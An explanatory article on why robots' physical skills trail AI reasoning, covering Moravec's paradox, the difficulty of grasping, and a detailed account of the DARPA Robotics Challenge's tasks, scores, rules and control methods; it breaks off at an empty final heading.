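# Why robots' physical skills lag behind machine reasoning, and what the DARPA Robotics Challenge showed

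## The gap between machine reasoning and physical skill

Robots' physical skills lag well behind what artificial intelligence (AI) can do with text, code and mathematics, even though much of robots' software now comes from AI. On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that work on a task by themselves, found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's report that month, "Why would you ruin your career?" In November Anthropic, a rival company, announced in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that, using tools, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025.

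No robot, meanwhile, reliably gets through any door or up any staircase it meets. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a November 2026 test in which leading language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) controlled a simulated humanoid. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack. The DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC), a US contest for disaster-response robots, is an older and more public record of the same weakness. Its two physical rounds, in 2013 and 2015, took place on courses the robots' builders did not control.

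Roboticists divide physical skill into manipulation (changing the position or state of objects by touching them) and locomotion (moving the robot's own body from place to place). Doing both at once, such as walking through a door while holding it open, is called loco-manipulation. Deni Ellis Béchard's Scientific American article *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* gives the human example of carrying a bowl of soup across a messy bedroom in the dark, where every movement needs constant correction.

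The difficulty grows with the number of degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways a joint or body can move. A loose cup has six because it can move in three directions and turn about three axes. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to bring its gripper to the cup from any angle, and laboratory arms often have seven. The humanoid in the dishwasher test has 29 joints. A human hand alone has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (Newman, 2026, *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*).

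In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's joints from a distance, moment by moment. Otherwise, a policy controls them. A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Onlookers often cannot tell whether a person or a policy is in control. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, a maker of robot cameras, said in Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) that most humanoids the public sees are either teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores.

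### Moravec's paradox

The mismatch is much older than chatbots. Its best-known statement is in *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard, perhaps impossible, to give them even "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. Others later called this Moravec's paradox.

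Moravec was generalising from the disappointing progress in robotics that he recounts in *The Universal Robot* (1991). By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but robotics could still offer only a complicated, unreliable machine for moving the pieces. The robotics company Physical Intelligence made a similar observation in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), noting that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International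 Mathematical Olympiad but could not write down the answer with a pencil.

Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and in his view people are not very good at it. They do not notice this because nobody did it better until computers arrived. They also overlook their own skill at walking and grasping, since everyone else has it too.

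He also estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic but a million times less capable at perception and movement. Extrapolating from the circuitry of the retina, he estimated that matching a whole human brain would take ten trillion calculations a second. He expected faster computers to close much of the gap, and thought that a first "universal robot", able to cope with stairs and handle most objects, might appear between 2000 and 2010, running at about a billion calculations a second.

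That forecast failed, even though a present-day phone far exceeds a billion calculations a second. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, which is more than Moravec estimated but still similar to a single H100, a chip common in data centres. Since the universal robot does not exist despite this computing power, a shortage of calculation is unlikely to be the main thing holding robots back now.

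Erdil, a researcher then at the forecasting group Epoch AI, thinks Moravec's explanation is partly right but inadequate. Basic communication is also an ancient skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have greatly improved survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but he argues that communication did not meet the second for most of its history, because a good communicator gains little among bad ones.

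He also argues that, contrary to a common view, evolution could not have written the skill of grasping into the genes connection by connection. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, which would take about 100 terabytes to describe at one byte each, while he estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. Evolution could shape the brain's layout and its way of learning, and each child then learns to grasp. On this account, people have an advantage over robots because their learning machinery, eyes and hands are very good.

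The same account explains why the paradox surprises people. Erdil says that strong selection leaves nearly everyone about equally able at a task, and people take this similarity as a sign that the task is easy. Mathematics seems hard to them because mathematical talent varies enormously.

### How well the observation holds up

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected in January 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has ever measured whether the paradox holds. A fair test would rate a broad sample of tasks by how hard they are for people and for machines, then look for a negative correlation. AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. They leave out the thousands that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and the many that seem hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading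 undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks will show the paradox whether or not it holds in general.

Some tasks on Moravec's hard list have also become easier for machines, which shows that a skill can look very hard for decades and then improve quickly. Object recognition was a standard example of a hard task until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at it. As Narayanan points out, the scientific ideas largely predated *Mind Children*, but researchers had not yet run them on suitable hardware.

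Everyday language is harder to fit to the evolutionary explanation. In 1991 Moravec wrote that AI programs "exhibit no shred of common sense", giving the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He listed common-sense knowledge alongside perception and movement among the things computers did a million times worse than people. Language models now converse fluently about most subjects. Erdil argues that language is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, so computers should have mastered it early. This is reasonable, but he made the argument two years after ChatGPT was released, and an explanation that can class a skill as either easy or hard for machines once the result is known does not explain very much.

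His forecasts are a better test, because he made them in advance. In December 2024 he expected automation to reach software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, and to reach car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Two years on, that order looks right. Narayanan did less well on this point. He called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, and within the year AI had solved Navier–Stokes. But he also suggested that machine reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, ways to get immediate and accurate feedback on an answer. Mathematics has verifiers, and law mostly does not. The results of autumn 2026 fit that suggestion rather well.

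So the paradox survives as a loose heuristic, and its claim about movement has held up best. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* concluded in December 2025 that the field "remains far from achieving robust and general-purpose capability". Newman wrote in September 2026 that there was still no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people could try. The lag is shrinking in places. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues had a general-purpose AI model command a fixed arm, which succeeded in 104 of 108 real tabletop trials. However, a successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm spent 211 of them waiting for the model to reason. The researchers call such systems "not yet practical".

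Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. People don't post instructions online for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. That would also explain why machines became good at language first, since people had already written so much.

### Picking up a glass

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example of picking up a glass to show what is missing from the written record. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says that a robot must perceive very precisely where the glass is, move its fingertips there, and close them appropriately. Engineers commonly describe this work as a five-step loop: sense, estimate, plan, act, and feel the result.

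The robot first collects images from its cameras and the angle of each joint from sensors in the joints. Software then has to estimate from the images where the glass stands and how it is turned, which is difficult because transparent objects with reflections are hard to capture clearly on camera. The images also don't directly show how heavy or slippery the glass is.

Next, the software plans where to put the fingers and how to move the arm without knocking the bottle off the table. It then converts the gripper's target position and orientation into an angle for every joint, a calculation called inverse kinematics.

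A robot's arm does not end up quite where the calculation put it. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, ran nine AI models on a real two-armed robot, and all nine had trouble with sagging arms and with cameras whose angle of view shifted the apparent position of objects. The same motion can also produce different results. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* describes Goldberg's demonstration of a robot pushing a bottle across a table in the same way and with the same force each time. The bottle kept stopping in slightly different places, partly because of microscopic bumps in the table's surface. A better plan does not prevent these errors, so the robot has to detect and correct them.

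In one task set by Leet and colleagues, a robot had to stack bowls too wide for its gripper, so it could lift a bowl only by pinching the thin side wall. The gripper's reading was 0.02 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), whether it had pinched the wall or empty air, so the only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. The five stronger models consistently did that, and they finished the stack in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker models often misread the number and wasted moves regrasping a bowl the robot already held, and they finished in at most 25% of trials.

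A robot moves, feels the result and adjusts its next movement. The time this loop takes matters because a glass that slips out of the robot's fingers falls about five centimetres in the first tenth of a second. A walking robot runs the same loop as its feet meet the floor, and it cannot stop halfway through a step to work out its next movement.

### Errors, attempts and checkers

A program that proves theorems works under much easier conditions than a robot. A wrong line in a proof damages nothing, so the program can discard it and start again. Each attempt takes little computation, so thousands of copies can run at once. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, software can also check whether each step is valid.

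Together these conditions can make a low success rate good enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A program that finds a proof only once in a hundred tries has a more than 99% chance of finding it in 500, and the checker identifies the correct proof. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true probability is lower, but repeated attempts still help. They help in much the same way with software that comes with good tests.

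A robot's chore is a chain of steps. If each of k steps succeeds with probability p, and no failure can be corrected, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^k, so ten steps at 95% each succeed together only about 60% of the time. Robots do better when they can retry, and Leet and colleagues found that the models could usually identify how to recover from a failed action. The stronger models' trials usually ended with an error that could not be undone, such as knocking an object off the table, bumping a safe shut too early, or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that unsafe actions by a language model damaged the researchers' equipment.

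Physics simulators make it easier for robots to practice some skills many times. Goldberg says they work pretty well for running and acrobatics, but that simulation "doesn't seem to work" for useful work with the hands. Even in simulation, software can misjudge whether a robot has completed a task. Bagherieh and colleagues reviewed 173 simulated episodes that a benchmark's software had marked as failures and found that in 44 of them the result satisfied the instruction.

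## The DARPA Robotics Challenge: tasks, rules and scores

In March 2011, lethal radiation at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant kept workers from reaching a valve that could have vented hydrogen, which later exploded and devastated the plant. Sufficiently advanced robots might have averted the disaster, according to DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013). DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research with military uses. In April 2012 it announced a contest for robots that could do this kind of emergency work.

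DARPA wanted robots with supervised autonomy, in which a person gives a command such as "Open the door" and the robot finds the handle, applies the right force and moves its own limbs. In a real disaster, the radio link might be too poor for anyone to steer each movement from outside. DARPA also wanted the robots to be able to use ordinary tools, and to be operable by people with little or no training in robotics.

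DARPA ran contests for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007, in which teams could start from an existing car. Teams building disaster robots had no such starting point, so the organisers gave some of them development money and let others enter at their own expense, as they explained in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2013).

### The simulated round and the supplied robot

A team could build its own robot or write software for Atlas, a two-legged humanoid that DARPA bought from Boston Dynamics. DARPA held the Virtual Robotics Challenge in June 2013 to decide which software teams would get an Atlas. It took place in simulation and had three tasks. The robot had to climb into a vehicle, drive it and climb out, then walk over increasingly rough ground, and finally connect a hose to a spigot.

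The draft of DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012) planned five runs of each task, each with different object positions, friction and communications quality. The best four would count. DARPA would rank teams by how much of the tasks they completed. It would break ties first by how little data they exchanged with the robot, which it used as a rough measure of autonomy, and then by time. Three heavy shocks, of the kind a fall produces, would reduce a run's score to zero.

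The winner was the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola. Its simulated robot had to cope with more variation than any real robot later met in the contest. Fifteen runs under changing conditions are good evidence of reliability in simulation, whereas the first physical round gave each team only one attempt at each task.

Sixteen teams took part in that round, the Trials. Nine had built their own robots and seven used Atlas, according to Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*. The Atlas teams had much less time with their hardware. MIT could not accept its robot until August 2013, because the US Department of Commerce had classified it as a munition and the university does not allow munitions on campus. That left MIT four months to prepare. Schaft, a Tokyo company using its own design, had 20 months, and its founders came from a laboratory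 that had been building humanoids for more than a decade.

### The Trials, December 2013

The Trials took place on 20 and 21 December 2013 at the Homestead-Miami Speedway in Florida. Each of the eight tasks had its own station, as Vision Systems Design's *Google's Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes:

- **Vehicle:** drive a utility vehicle through a course, get out and leave the end zone.
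- **Terrain:** cross three stretches of rough ground.
- **Ladder:** climb an industrial ladder.
- **Debris:** remove ten pieces of debris and go through the doorway behind them.
- **Door:** go through a push door, a pull door and a pull door with a weighted closer.
- **Wall:** cut a piece out of a wall with a cordless drill.
- **Valve:** close three valves.
- **Hose:** carry a fire hose to a pipe fitting and attach it.

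Each team had 30 minutes per task. Hackaday's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials Wrap Up* (2013) explains that a task had three parts worth one point each, and that a robot earned a bonus point for completing all three without human intervention. The maximum across the eight tasks was therefore 32. Operators directed every robot from a distance, so "intervention" here must mean people stepping in on the course.

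The robots drew power through a cord and communicated through a cable. Overhead safety lines kept them from hitting the ground when they lost their balance. But DARPA made the operators' work harder by slowing the connection to 100 kilobits a second, with a half-second delay, for minutes at a time.

Schaft won with 27 points. IHMC scored 20, Tartan Rescue from Carnegie Mellon University 18, MIT 16, and RoboSimian from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory 14. TRACLabs and WRECS, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, had 11 each, and Lockheed Martin's Trooper had 9. THOR, ViGIR and the South Korean team KAIST had 8 each, and HKU and DRC-Hubo had 3 each. Chiron, Mojavaton and NASA's Valkyrie scored nothing. Together the 16 teams earned 156 of 512 possible points, or about 30%.

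Gill Pratt, who ran the programme for DARPA, was delighted. He had said beforehand that he would be "thrilled if even one team scored half the points available", and four teams did.

Teams did worst at driving. Andra Keay, head of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, noted in Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) that only four teams scored any points in the vehicle task. Even Schaft got just one of the four available points, and the only other points it lost were two in the door task.

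Some of the low scores were due more to a lack of time than to the robots' limits. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) decided early on to skip driving because it would take too much work, according to the team's final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017). The team set up a practice ladder but never got round to using it, and scored no points on the ladder task in Florida. It expected only one point for debris because its robot could do the task, but not within 30 minutes.

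### The Finals, June 2015

Schaft had the lead but withdrew before the finals to work on its first commercial product. Google had bought the company, which had already given up its DARPA funding in March 2014. When it did, DARPA added the three teams with 8 points to its list of finalists, and one of them, KAIST, went on to win.

The Finals took place on 5 and 6 June 2015 at the Fairplex in Pomona, California. The robots had to do all the tasks in sequence within an hour, compared with a total of four hours at the Trials. They carried their own batteries and had no cable or safety line. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' official account, lists the eight tasks as drive, egress (getting out of the vehicle), door, valve, wall, surprise, rubble and stairs. Each task was worth one point. Every team had one run each day, and its better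 run counted. Teams with equal points were ranked by time.

Communications got much worse once a robot had gone through the door. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant who attended, writes in Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015) that operators then had a link of 9,600 bits a second, plus one-second bursts at 300 megabits a second, for which they might wait up to half a minute. Many teams used a burst to get detailed images and 3D scans, sent the robot an instruction, and then waited for the next burst to see the result.

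In June 2014 DARPA announced that nobody would be allowed to help a robot that fell or got stuck, but it later relaxed this important rule. In March 2015 Pratt still told journalists that fallen robots would have to get up by themselves, but then conceded that teams might lift them and accept a time penalty. At the Finals, the penalty was ten minutes. Erik Sofge's July 2015 Popular Science article, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, describes the change. Nearly every team whose robot fell took the penalty, and some took it more than once.

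Twenty-five teams qualified for the Finals and 23 competed. DARPA's list of qualified teams has 25 names, but its final standings omit Intelligent Pioneer from China and NEDO-Hydra from Japan. Keay gives the same two numbers, and Sofge's figure of 24 robots seems to be a mistake.

These were the leading teams in DARPA's standings:

| Team | Robot | Points | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | DRC-Hubo, a humanoid with wheels on its knees and ankles | 8 | 44:28 |
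| IHMC | Running Man, an Atlas | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | CHIMP, with tracks on its arms and legs | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue | Momaro, with four legs ending in wheels | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | RoboSimian, with four limbs and added wheels | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | Atlas | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | Warner, an Atlas | 7 | 56:06 |

Twelve more teams scored between 1 and 6 points, and four scored nothing. KAIST won $2 million, IHMC $1 million and Tartan Rescue $500,000. IHMC's final report confirms the team's time. Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues confirm in *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) that their robot completed seven tasks in 34 minutes.

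Four of the top five robots combined legs with wheels or tracks, and the course suited them. For the rubble task, teams could choose between a field of cinder blocks and one of loose debris. Templeton reports that the debris was so light that heavy wheeled robots pushed through it. KAIST, which had prepared for a harder task, complained that this was too easy. The two-legged robots that got this far all chose the cinder blocks, so robots could earn the same point for very different achievements.

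The teams with 7 points also missed different tasks. Momaro and RoboSimian did not climb the stairs, according to *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues), which draws on the teams' own accounts. WPI-CMU, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, attempted every task but failed to cut the wall on either day.

### How the tasks shrank

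The course in Pomona was much easier than the one DARPA had described three years before. Sofge compared the two task by task:

| Announced in 2012 | Run at the Finals in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Drive a utility vehicle | Drive one, starting in position, usually with modifications to suit the robot |
| Cross rubble on foot | Cross cinder blocks or light debris |
| Remove debris from an entrance | Left out |
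| Open a door and enter a building | Open a push door and go through |
| Climb an industrial ladder and cross a walkway | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete panel with a tool | Cut a hole in drywall with a power tool |
| Find and close a valve near a leaking pipe | Turn the only valve on the course through 360 degrees |
| Connect a fire hose and turn on a valve | Surprise task: pull down a switch on day one, move a plug to another socket on day two |

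The plug had no prongs, and magnets held it in the socket. The robots no longer had to get into the vehicle, as they had in the simulated round, but getting out became a separate task. Sofge thought that every task DARPA had announced had become easier except the door.

But Sofge's comparison leaves out the 2013 Trials in Florida. That course included a ladder, a fire hose and debris that robots had to remove, and Schaft won all three of those tasks. Robots had already done some of the things that Sofge found missing in Pomona. The door task was also harder in Florida, with three doors, including one with a weighted closer.

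Between the Trials and the Finals, DARPA made several of the tasks easier but the conditions much harder. At the Trials, a robot could spend half an hour on the valve task alone, with wall power and a safety line to catch it if it fell. At the Finals, it had to drive a vehicle, climb out, open a door and reach the valve by itself, and a fall could end its run.

### Was it a "bust"?

Sofge called the contest a failure "on its own terms". DARPA had promised robots that would break through concrete, but the winner took nearly 45 minutes to do tasks that Sofge thought his kindergarten-age daughter could do in about ten. DRC-Hubo stood in front of a door for several minutes before turning the handle. Sofge complained that most people who had heard of the event at all knew it from videos of robots falling over. He wanted DARPA to hold another contest in which every robot would have to fall and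 get up again.

His precedent was DARPA's first desert race for driverless vehicles, in 2004. No vehicle finished the 150-mile course, and the best covered about seven and a half miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a race that was in some respects harder. The poor first result had been useful because DARPA repeated the test. DARPA did not continue the Robotics Challenge beyond 2015, and its website later stated that it had never planned to.

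Templeton had already argued, two days after the Finals, that the fall videos gave the wrong impression. Robots at the Trials fell too, but their safety lines caught them. At the Finals, eighteen months later, they worked without lines and with much less remote control. Keay backed a similar view with numbers. At the Trials, 13 of 16 teams scored points, and three earned more than half the available points. At the Finals, 19 of 23 scored, and ten earned more than half. Only four teams scored for driving at the Trials, while 18 attempted the drive at the Finals.

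These totals slightly exaggerate the improvement. An attempt at the drive did not necessarily earn a point, and most teams had modified their vehicles. The Finals also had easier tasks and counted only the better of each team's two runs. In their better runs, the 23 teams earned 93 of 184 possible points, or 51%. That is much higher than the 30% earned at the Trials, but the two events were different tests.

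Individual teams' results are better evidence of progress. At the Trials, IHMC did not drive and needed more than half an hour to clear a doorway. In Pomona, its robot drove, got out of the vehicle and completed the other six tasks in 50 minutes, with no power cord or safety line. KAIST scored nothing for doors or for cutting the wall in 2013, but did both on its winning run. Easier tasks cannot explain all of this improvement, so progress between the two rounds was real and quite fast.

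Sofge was right that the Finals fell far short of the 2012 announcement. "Bust" is a poor description of what the teams achieved in 18 months, but it is closer to the truth about the contest's practical purpose. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues were on the WPI-CMU team, whose robot never fell at the Finals, and they objected to the fall videos as superficial. Yet they also wrote in *No Falls, No Resets* that no robot in the contest, including their own, could have coped with the real Fukushima site.

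### How much the scores prove

Two runs are too few to establish how reliable a robot is. Tartan Rescue was the only team to complete all eight tasks on the first day, and its two runs were very different. IHMC scored seven points on the first day, when its robot fell twice, and eight on the second. MIT did worse on the second day because its robot was damaged on the first.

Because of luck, another pair of runs could easily have changed the order at the top. IHMC put its success rate for each task above 80%, both in its laboratory and in practice at the site. If the rate were exactly 80%, the tasks were independent and no resets were possible, the chance of completing all eight tasks would be 0.8^8, or about 17%, in a single run and 31% in at least one of two runs. At 90% per task, those chances rise to 43% and 68%. Resets improved the odds, because a robot could try again if it had ten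 minutes to spare. IHMC believed that with two more runs it could have finished one in about 35 minutes, which would have beaten KAIST's winning time.

Counting only the better run also gave teams little reward for consistency. WPI-CMU scored 14 of 16 points over the two days, one fewer than IHMC, but finished seventh. It was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or a reset. This may have been the most impressive result of the contest, since the robots were meant for places like radioactive buildings, where nobody can come to help them.

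Robots sometimes earned a point without doing the task as intended. Keay reports that some robots, including MIT's, scored by falling out of the vehicle or the doorway and landing over the finish line.

The teams also knew nearly all the tasks in advance and practised on copies of the course, so their scores are weak evidence of how the robots would have handled an unfamiliar door or a different kind of valve. Only the surprise task was kept from them, and it was a single simple action that changed once, between the first and second days. Even small differences from the practice course caused trouble. Atkeson and colleagues report that KAIST had problems because the drill bit at the Finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

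Finally, every score reflects the performance of a robot and its operators together. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared how teams divided the work between people and machine. They found that teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when they combined data from several sensors into views that operators could see from different angles. The operators also belonged to the teams that had built or programmed the robots, so the Finals did not test DARPA's original hope that people with almost no training in robotics could operate them.

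At the finals of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a later contest for remotely operated robots, judges operated the teams' robots. The NimbRo team's robot averaged 35 seconds per task over ten tasks, according to *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (2023). At the DARPA finals in Pomona, NimbRo had been the fastest of the leading teams, at almost five minutes per task. The tasks were different, so the two times are not a direct measure of progress. People also controlled the robots in both contests, so a faster time does not necessarily mean that a robot can do more by itself.

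## How the robots were controlled, and why runs failed

At the Finals, operators mostly pointed out objects and approved plans, while software worked out the movements. One example is the valve task, which MIT's Atlas robot completed on both days. *Director*, by Marion, Fallon and colleagues, describes the interface MIT built for the robot.

### Turning the valve

The valve task came right after the door task, so operators had only the slow, always-on radio link and occasional fast bursts. A 100-kilobyte photograph would have taken 83 seconds to send over the slow link and less than three milliseconds in a burst.

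The robot first scanned its surroundings automatically. Its laser scanner measured the distance to thousands of points on nearby surfaces, producing a rough 3D picture called a point cloud. A sweep took six seconds at the resolution MIT wanted. The robot also sent a camera image.

An operator then clicked on two points in the image, one on each side of the valve. This was the main human decision, because it told the software which object was the valve and where to look for it. The software searched that part of the point cloud and fitted a 3D model of a valve to it, which gave the valve's position and orientation. Software had trouble detecting a bad fit by itself, so MIT had the operator check the result and move the model if it was wrong.

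Next, the software adapted a stored plan for turning valves to the valve it had found. The plan included where the robot should stand, which depended on the hand it would use. A planner then chose the footsteps. Planning up to 16 steps on flat ground usually took less than a second, according to Kuindersma and colleagues' *Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design* (2015). The operator saw the proposed footsteps in the 3D scene and could accept, adjust or reject them.

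Once the robot stood in front of the valve, the software planned the arm's path and showed it to the operator as an animation for approval. MIT had a planner that could steer the arm around obstacles, but it took 10 to 60 seconds per plan and could produce awkward movements, so the team left out obstacle avoidance and relied on the operator to spot collisions in the preview.

After approval, the robot's whole-body controller carried out the movement. This software coordinates all the joints many times a second to keep the robot balanced while it does its task. It ran on the robot's own computers, so it did not need the radio link. When MIT lost its connection during a walk at the Finals, the robot finished its planned steps and stood waiting.

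MIT's valve sequence ran without interruption on both days. The robot used its left hand on the first day and its right hand on the second, but the two times differed by only seven seconds.

Other teams gave their operators slightly different jobs. Atkeson and colleagues describe how WPI-CMU's operator steered the robot to the valve and drew a line across it in the camera image, which software then used to locate the valve. NimbRo's operator had to set the valve's position and orientation manually, using a marker in a 3D display. Schwarz and colleagues report that the operator then started a series of stored movements and checked the hand's alignment through a camera in the hand. The hand could turn only 286 degrees, so it had to let go and grasp the valve again to complete a full turn. On the first run, a fingertip slipped into the valve and broke when the robot pulled its hand away.

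### Affordance templates

Roboticists call a stored plan of this kind an affordance template. The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions that a place or object makes possible, such as sitting on a chair, a rock or the ground. In *Affordance Templates for Shared Robot Control*, Hart, Dinh and Hambuchen (2014) describe how they applied the idea to NASA's humanoid Valkyrie for the 2013 Trials.

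The team's template for a valve was a virtual wheel with three hand positions attached, one just before the grasp, one at the grasp and one at the end of the turn. The supervisor dragged the wheel onto the valve in the point cloud, resized it if necessary, and sent the hand positions to the robot. The team also made templates for doors, hoses, walking, ladders and stairs.

The template works because it stores each hand position relative to the object. Let T be the valve's position and orientation in the room, and let G be the stored position and orientation of the hand relative to the valve. The hand's target in the room is then the product T·G. If the next valve is half a metre further left and tilted by 20 degrees, only T changes, and every hand position moves and tilts with it, so nobody has to plan the task again.

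The early templates stored only positions, so a supervisor could not, for example, tell the robot to turn a wheel with a certain torque. The supervisor also had to line up every template by eye. Valkyrie scored nothing at the Trials, so its results are little evidence for the method. MIT's more capable version for the Finals combined the object's model with the software for finding the object, where to stand, what posture to take before grasping and any special limits on the movement.

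Even so, Marion and colleagues found it hard to use what they had stored for one task in another. An experienced programmer had to spend considerable time writing each sequence, and a new object often needed its own planning rules. A template can be adapted much more easily to a valve in a new place than to a new kind of valve.

The approach has lasted, however. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) lists affordance templates among the foundations of the software that now runs IHMC's humanoids, and MIT's Director among its influences.

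### The whole-body quadratic program

An approved arm movement still leaves a difficult problem for the legs. Reaching forward shifts the robot's weight, and pulling on a valve also pulls the robot towards the valve. MIT and WPI-CMU both handled this with a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve very quickly. Details differed between teams, but in general form the controller looks for the accelerations v̇, contact forces λ and motor torques τ that

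minimise Σₖ αₖ ‖Aₖv̇ − bₖ‖²

while meeting four conditions:

- **Motion:** Mv̇ + h = Sᵀτ + Σⱼ Jⱼᵀλⱼ
- **Contact:** Jⱼv̇ + J̇ⱼv = 0
- **Friction:** λⱼ = Σᵢ βᵢⱼ(nⱼ + μⱼdᵢⱼ), where no βᵢⱼ is negative
- **Motor limits:** τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The expression to minimise measures how badly the robot misses its goals. Goal k might be to move the right hand along its path or to keep the body's weight over the feet. Aₖ converts joint accelerations into the acceleration of the hand or body, bₖ is the planned value, and αₖ is a weight for how important the goal is. The robot usually cannot meet every goal exactly, so these weights determine which ones it compromises on.

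The motion condition is Newton's second law for the whole robot. M represents the robot's masses and their distribution, and h represents the effects of gravity and the robot's current speed. The right side contains the forces that cause the motion. The matrix Sᵀ applies the motor torques τ to the joints that have motors, and Jⱼᵀ converts the force λⱼ at contact point j, such as a corner of a foot, into its effect on every joint.

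Six of the robot's degrees of freedom have no motor, because they describe how its whole body moves and turns in space. An Atlas can move its body sideways only by pressing its feet against the floor so that the floor pushes back, so the controller has to choose contact forces as well as joint accelerations. The motion equation then gives the torques.

The contact condition keeps a planted foot from moving. Here v is the current velocity of each degree of freedom, Jⱼ converts those velocities into the velocity of the contact point, and J̇ⱼ is the rate at which Jⱼ changes. Setting the sum to zero keeps the contact point from accelerating.

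The friction condition limits the force the floor can exert on the foot. The direction nⱼ points straight out of the surface, each dᵢⱼ points along it, and μⱼ is the coefficient of friction. The unknown amounts βᵢⱼ cannot be negative, so the floor cannot pull the foot down. The sideways force cannot exceed μⱼ times the force pressing the foot to the floor. If μⱼ is 0.5 and the foot presses down with 400 newtons, the sideways force is at most 200 newtons.

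The problem is quadratic because it squares the errors. At each moment the controller has estimates of the robot's position and speed, so M, h and Jⱼ are fixed and all four conditions are linear. Such a problem has a single lowest value and no other local minima where the solver could get stuck. Kuindersma, Permenter and Tedrake's *An Efficiently Solvable Quadratic Program for Stabilizing Dynamic Locomotion* describes a special solver that ran 1,000 times a second for a simulated Atlas with 34 degrees of freedom.

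The controller from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) worked from similar information. A walking or driving program gave it limits on the motion, a target for the change in the body's momentum, and a list of available contacts, according to IHMC's *Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response with a Humanoid Robot* (2017).

The quadratic program covers only the present instant, so it can choose an acceleration that causes trouble half a second later. MIT reduced this problem by adding a term to the goals that estimated the later consequences of each choice, using a much simpler model of walking. A simple model leaves things out, though. Atkeson and colleagues had trouble with ankle joint limits when their robot stepped down, and they had to add special rules to keep it away from them.

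When a foot lands or a hand touches a wall, new contact forces also enter the problem the controller solves, and the solution can jump suddenly and make the robot shake. WPI-CMU handled this by including every possible contact all the time and gradually fading each one in or out. This problem was one reason teams avoided touching handrails and walls.

### How much the robots did by themselves

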